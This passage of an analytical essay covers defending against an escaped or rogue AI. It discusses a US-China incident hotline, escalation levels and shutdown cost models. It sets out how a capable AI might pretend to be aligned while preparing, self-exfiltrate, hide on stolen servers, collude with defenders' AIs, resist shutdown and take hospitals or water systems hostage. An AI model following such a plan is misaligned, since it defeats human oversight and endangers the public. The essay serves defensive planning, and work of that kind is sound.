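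A mistaken alarm is more dangerous when the response is more severe. If it disconnects a server, someone can reconnect it, but a missile strike is irreversible and may provoke another. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that President Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions. The agreement leaves room for automatic defence, but the two governments would have to apply it to cyberattacks on military systems, where it is less clear what counts as a military decision.

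Permission to act also doesn't help defenders until someone notices a problem. OpenAI could have suspended the agent in the Medicare portal at any time, but for weeks it didn't know that it should.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to establish a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes the earlier proposal, which was almost exactly what RAND's players had asked for. Each side could warn the other about a rogue AI anywhere in the world, or explain that one of its own systems had done something that might look like an attack.

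The model for an AI incidents hotline is the direct line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Christian Ruhl retells how the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to send his reports by telegram during the crisis and hope that the messenger wasn't delayed on the way. Leaders later used the line in several crises, including the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

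An AI channel would be most valuable if a hosted AI escaped in one of the two countries and attacked the other. The operator's government could explain what had happened, share what it knew about the system and report when it had shut the machines down, which would give the victim less reason to prepare for war. If the AI were dispersed, the two governments could compare what they were finding on their own networks and notice if someone was trying to make each suspect the other.

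But neither government can pass on a warning that it hasn't received. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents, and that bills that would require it have stalled in Congress. The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides their supervision among several agencies. Under these arrangements, Beijing might have learned about an intrusion like the Australian one only after 84 days, or not at all.

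The governments also have to agree on what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country would probably trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Using Triolo's threshold, they would learn of an escaped AI earlier but also receive many trivial warnings, each revealing something about a company's weaknesses to a rival. If they waited for the kind of harm Chan describes, people might die before the first call.

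A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The other side would then have to decide whether holding back was prudent or naive. It could ask for evidence, such as logs or proof of a shutdown, but even a truthful government might refuse to open a secret project to its main rival.

The channel may fail when relations are worst. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channel also needs equipment that an AI hasn't compromised, and staff who can recognise each other without relying on a voice or video that an AI could fake.

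The two governments have made limited progress since September. On 10 November Bessent described the channel as something they had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. The two governments could make the channel more useful by rehearsing an incident together. Congress could also give American companies a reporting deadline, which would help even if Beijing did not respond through the channel.

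## Could an AI escalate in return?

Even if defenders identify an AI in time, they have to consider what it might do when they cut its power or freeze its money. If it could respond with something worse, it would have escalation dominance, and people would gain little by moving the conflict to another domain. No AI seems to have that advantage in 2026. The more serious worry is that a capable AI would avoid open conflict until it had it.

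### Five levels of conflict

An AI acting on nobody's orders could meet its opponents at five levels. (A state-directed AI attack is different, because the government behind it keeps whatever army, banks and nuclear weapons it already had.)

| Level | Who has the advantage today | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion and defence | The AI, against ordinary organisations | Defenders using AI to find and fix weaknesses first |
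| Disruption of services | People, narrowly, while they can make repairs by hand | Loss of manual controls, or of staff who can use them |
| Legal and financial pressure | People | Human front men, stolen computing power or a protective government |
| Physical attack on computers | People, by a wide margin | Copies in too many places, or AI control of armed drones and robots |
| Mass harm | Neither can win this way, but people have more to lose | Preparations that limit the harm |

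AI agents have already broken into organisations that weren't expecting them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses three cases from 2026: Hugging Face, the Australian health portal and RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. But at Hugging Face and in Australia, breaking in did not protect the agents from their operator.

An AI has less to lose from disrupted services than people do. It needs electricity and a network, while people also need hospitals and clean water. So far, repair crews have made up for this disadvantage, as in Ukraine and Poland. Nobody has yet reported an AI causing a long blackout on its own, so it's unclear how well crews would cope with an AI that attacked many plants at once.

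An AI can't respond in kind to a court order or a frozen account, but it could threaten to publish a judge's private messages, or steal from the bank that froze its money. Either might frighten one official, but a government could give the case to another.

People have their biggest advantage when they physically attack the computers an AI runs on. Drones disabled large parts of Amazon's and Yandex's cloud services in 2026, and an AI running in those data centers would have had no weapons to respond with. An AI might get weapons by hacking into autonomous ones that an army has already deployed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes this method, though the paper is mainly about small groups of people using AI to seize power. Controlling a fraction of the army might be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Those coups are a weaker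 precedent for an AI with no human leader, because soldiers often stay out of a coup when they expect to serve whoever wins, and they would have less reason to expect to serve an AI.

At the highest level of escalation, people's weapons don't help them much. People could hardly use nuclear weapons against a dispersed AI without killing their own citizens, and an AI has no citizens of its own. Its need for human labour may not restrain it if it only wants to win the current contest. If Jervis is right that the side more afraid of disaster gives way first, people would probably give way before the AI.

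People are therefore strongest at the middle levels of escalation. They would do best to end the conflict there, by getting court orders, disconnecting cables and seizing servers, before the AI can threaten anything worse.

### Why a capable AI might wait

An AI that understood this would try not to fight in the middle of the escalation ladder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that improves itself, prepares in secret and only then acts openly. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the secret stage: the AI makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes from human control. Once it acts openly, it might start by killing people to remove any opposition.

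Bostrom's AI has "superpowers", such as hacking or strategic planning at a level well beyond the rest of civilisation combined. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs with roughly human abilities could win by numbers. He supposes that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for:

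10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

It could instead run 300 million copies for one year, a number equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. For comparison, at the earlier figure of 10,000 copies per megawatt, the New Carlisle site could run about 10 million copies of a much less capable model.

These copies would be vulnerable at first, because people could bomb or switch off the few places that house most of the servers. Karnofsky therefore expects hostile AIs to behave well and earn money for their owners while they wait, much as most rebels avoid hopeless attacks until they can band together. The AIs would also look for an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment without anyone shutting them down. Human allies could rent it in their own names in return for money or a promise of good treatment later. Or the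 AIs could secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work.

Limiting the number of AIs might not prevent this. Karnofsky argues that if people reserved only a tiny share of the world's computing power for human-level AI, an AI that escaped would find plenty of other computers to rent or hijack, with little competition for them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reach a similar conclusion about a smarter-than-human AI in *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that by the time its operators noticed an escape, the AI might have found refuge in a rogue state's data centre or be running smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. It would know its own weaknesses better than people do and "would plan accordingly".

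If they are right, we can infer little about the most dangerous case from people's present advantage, because a capable AI wouldn't start an attack that defenders could end by unplugging machines.

### What the plan depends on

The argument assumes that the AI can hide for a long time, that its plans will work, and that it can gain enough control over the physical world. Each assumption is uncertain.

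Hiding becomes harder as the preparations grow. Suppose an AI has 100 human helpers, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing it in any year. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that none of them does is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 over one year

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05 over three years

The real odds could be better for the AI, because helpers who think they work for an ordinary company have little to reveal, and the police could find one server room without finding the others. The odds could also be worse, because investigators can follow payments and network traffic as well as people.

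An AI also may not be able to wait as long as it likes. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon may take significant risks. Developers often release a new model within months of the last one, so an AI might have to choose between acting before it is ready and losing its chance.

A premature attempt would at least warn people. Karnofsky expects some warnings but doubts that people would stop the AIs in time, because calm could turn to fighting quickly, as it can in revolutions. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that when tests showed models planning to steal their own weights, companies found reasons to dismiss each incident. Their complaint seems a little too harsh given the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

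The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, was an early critic of the assumption about planning. Bostrom had argued that slightly better brains gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. He asked whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant, rather than a person, is to a mouse.

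An AI also couldn't rehearse a plan against the whole world. It could try its hacking tools on copies of common software, but it couldn't test how presidents, generals and banks would react. This is a reason to doubt that the AI would win, but a weaker reason to expect little harm, because even a failed plan could kill many people.

The third assumption, physical control, depends at first on human help. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI might not have to pay or deceive people, because it could ask them. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had not tried to organise them. Another AI's output caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. But drawing a crowd for an evening is much easier than keeping thousands of people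 working in chip factories.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AIs could maintain and expand their own population if all humans died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years, because he has seen too many robots take longer than expected. Six years ago he thought sidewalk delivery robots were about to be everywhere, but they still aren't, even though the technology worked.

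They also disagree about chip factories. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because workers know things about the machines that aren't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by experiment.

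An AI could manage this sooner if it directed people with cameras and earpieces to do the physical work. Cotra suggests a few thousand people might be enough if robots did most of the work. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because mines, forests and telephone poles are spread across the world. He also hopes people wouldn't tolerate being directed this way.

Threatening people requires much less physical control than living without them. The AI would still depend on the people it was threatening, however.

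The assumptions also partly conflict. An AI that secretly built a million robots would depend less on people but would be much harder to hide. The AI would avoid this problem if people built the robots and openly put AI in charge of them. Karnofsky considers that likely because it would be profitable.

### Can people prepare first?

People can use the waiting period too. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences should be in the systems an attacker would have to get through, not in the AI itself. Email filters and well-protected power networks work against criminals and would also work against an escaped AI. Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker does, as Google has done with open-source software. Companies can also limit each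 AI's access to what its task requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider it speculative that an AI acting against its developer's intentions would cause a catastrophe. They exclude military AI from their analysis, so their case for optimism doesn't cover much of what a government might do with AI.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* introduces a 2026 follow-up essay that sets out the disadvantages of drastic measures. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the argument, summarises the essay's objections: such measures restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, burden people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government procedures. The essay favours resilience, which means many small improvements instead of one big intervention. An emergency internet shutdown would burden millions of innocent people, though during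 an attack the harm would no longer be hypothetical.

Their critics answer that there may be little time for small improvements. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and that its abilities will then jump. It also disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly through the economy. If a jump came in two years, many power companies would still be using equipment they had planned to replace later. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow effects so far don't make AI an ordinary invention, but calls some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice plausible, such as not slowing down defensive uses of AI, which it calls especially important.

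Karnofsky raises a more fundamental problem, which is that spreading AI among many companies and governments creates no balance of power if the defenders' AIs secretly cooperate with the attacker. The joint attack on Hugging Face shows that AIs can cooperate, but all the agents came from one company, so it is weak evidence that AIs from rival developers would work together. Defenders could reduce the risk by having simpler, more reliable systems check the most capable ones, a method Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

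Some preparations make sense whichever side is right. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Defenders can reduce vulnerability with better security and reduce the consequences with backup supplies, without knowing what an AI wants. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that in bad futures, a country's survival could depend on its ability to withstand and recover from AI-caused disruption.

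Gruetzemacher recommends safeguards that rely on physical or mathematical limits, because even a superintelligent AI couldn't get around those. For example, people should be able to shut down a power station by hand, and restarting it should require two people on site. Robots should stop working unless they regularly receive authorisation from equipment that people control. He concedes that his examples need much more technical work and that it's unclear which organisation could manage it all.

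### Taking hostages

An AI could stop people from shutting it down without defeating them. It could break into the systems that run hospitals or water supplies and threaten to wreck them if anyone deleted its copies. If a hospital already relied on the AI for its daily work, the AI wouldn't have to make the threat, because shutting it down would disrupt the hospital.

Small countries have protected themselves from stronger ones in a similar way. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's nuclear reactor at Yongbyon. American planners were confident they could destroy it, but North Korea could have responded by shelling Seoul and starting a war. The two governments negotiated a freeze on the reactor instead. Karnofsky expects people to be just as hesitant to attack an AI headquarters that has enough weapons and human allies. They might also be unsure how dangerous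 it is, since its plans could remain unclear even after they know it exists.

Gruetzemacher classifies hostile AIs by how capable they are and how deeply they are embedded in infrastructure. Just after an escape, in what he calls the "self-exfiltration window", a capable AI may still depend on a few computers that people can identify. Once that window closes, people have more to lose by attacking the AI with each additional system it enters.

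Taking hostages has disadvantages for the AI, however. It has to reveal itself, which ends the secrecy its plan relied on. Proving that it controls a hospital's network also shows the hospital what to disconnect. And people may not believe it would leave the hospital alone if they gave in.

A threat of mass harm, such as a biological attack, would be harder to handle. Defenders can inspect a hospital's network, but they may have no quick way to check whether the AI has a dangerous pathogen or people willing to release it. RAND's extinction study suggests that an AI would need considerable human help to carry out the worst threats. A government might still decide not to escalate, because wrongly dismissing a single threat could kill more people than anything the AI had done so far. Bluffing would take little effort, although an AI that bluffed repeatedly would lose credibility. Defenders could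 weaken any such threat in advance with good disease surveillance and emergency medical supplies.

### How this changes the decision

The earlier model can show how these threats affect the choice to move a contest elsewhere. Moving pays if:

(p_m − p_s)V > (c_m − c_s) + rL

V is the loss if the attack succeeds, *r* is the chance that the attacker escalates in return, and L is the additional loss if it does. As before, moving raises the chance of stopping the attack from 0.2 to 0.6, and staying causes a loss of 2. Now suppose the AI has spread so widely that defenders would have to disconnect much of the country's internet, causing a loss of 300 instead of 15. All the numbers are illustrative.

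| Situation | V | r | L | Damage avoided | Extra cost and risk | Net gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 100 | 0.2 | 50 | 40 | 308 | −268 |
| Attack ten times as harmful | 1,000 | 0.2 | 50 | 400 | 308 | 92 |
| AI more likely to escalate | 1,000 | 0.4 | 50 | 400 | 318 | 82 |
| AI able to do more harm | 1,000 | 0.2 | 300 | 400 | 358 | 42 |
| Both | 1,000 | 0.4 | 300 | 400 | 418 | −18 |

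The shutdown would make no sense against the original attack but would be worthwhile against one ten times as harmful. It is still worthwhile if the AI becomes either more willing to escalate or able to do more harm. If both happen, the defenders do better not to escalate, even though they are losing as things stand.

Gruetzemacher proposes a simpler rule, under which defenders take a drastic measure once the AI's damage roughly equals the damage the measure would do. Here, they would act when V reaches about 300. With *r* at 0.2 and L at 50, the model's threshold is 770, because the shutdown raises the probability of success by only 0.4. His rule fits best when a measure is almost certain to work and the attack is almost certain to succeed without it.

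A shutdown also costs more the longer it lasts. Gruetzemacher warns that if people restore the networks before removing the AI, they will face the same problem again. In the second row of the table, a longer shutdown that cost 400 instead of 300 would turn the gain of 92 into a loss of 8.

Taking hostages protects the AI only if people think they are safer doing nothing. Suppose they believe there is a 0.4 chance that it will do the extra harm whether or not they attack. That risk then makes no difference to the comparison, so attacking gains them 102 even in the last row. To avoid this, an AI would have to convince people that it would keep its word, which may be as hard as convincing an AI that people would keep theirs.

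Defenders can also reduce L beforehand. If hospitals could work from paper records and water companies could open their valves by hand, the harm from counter-escalation might fall from 300 to 150. In the last row, moving would then gain 42 instead of losing 18. Gruetzemacher expects such preparations to make leaders more likely to order a drastic shutdown, because they would know that the country can get through it.
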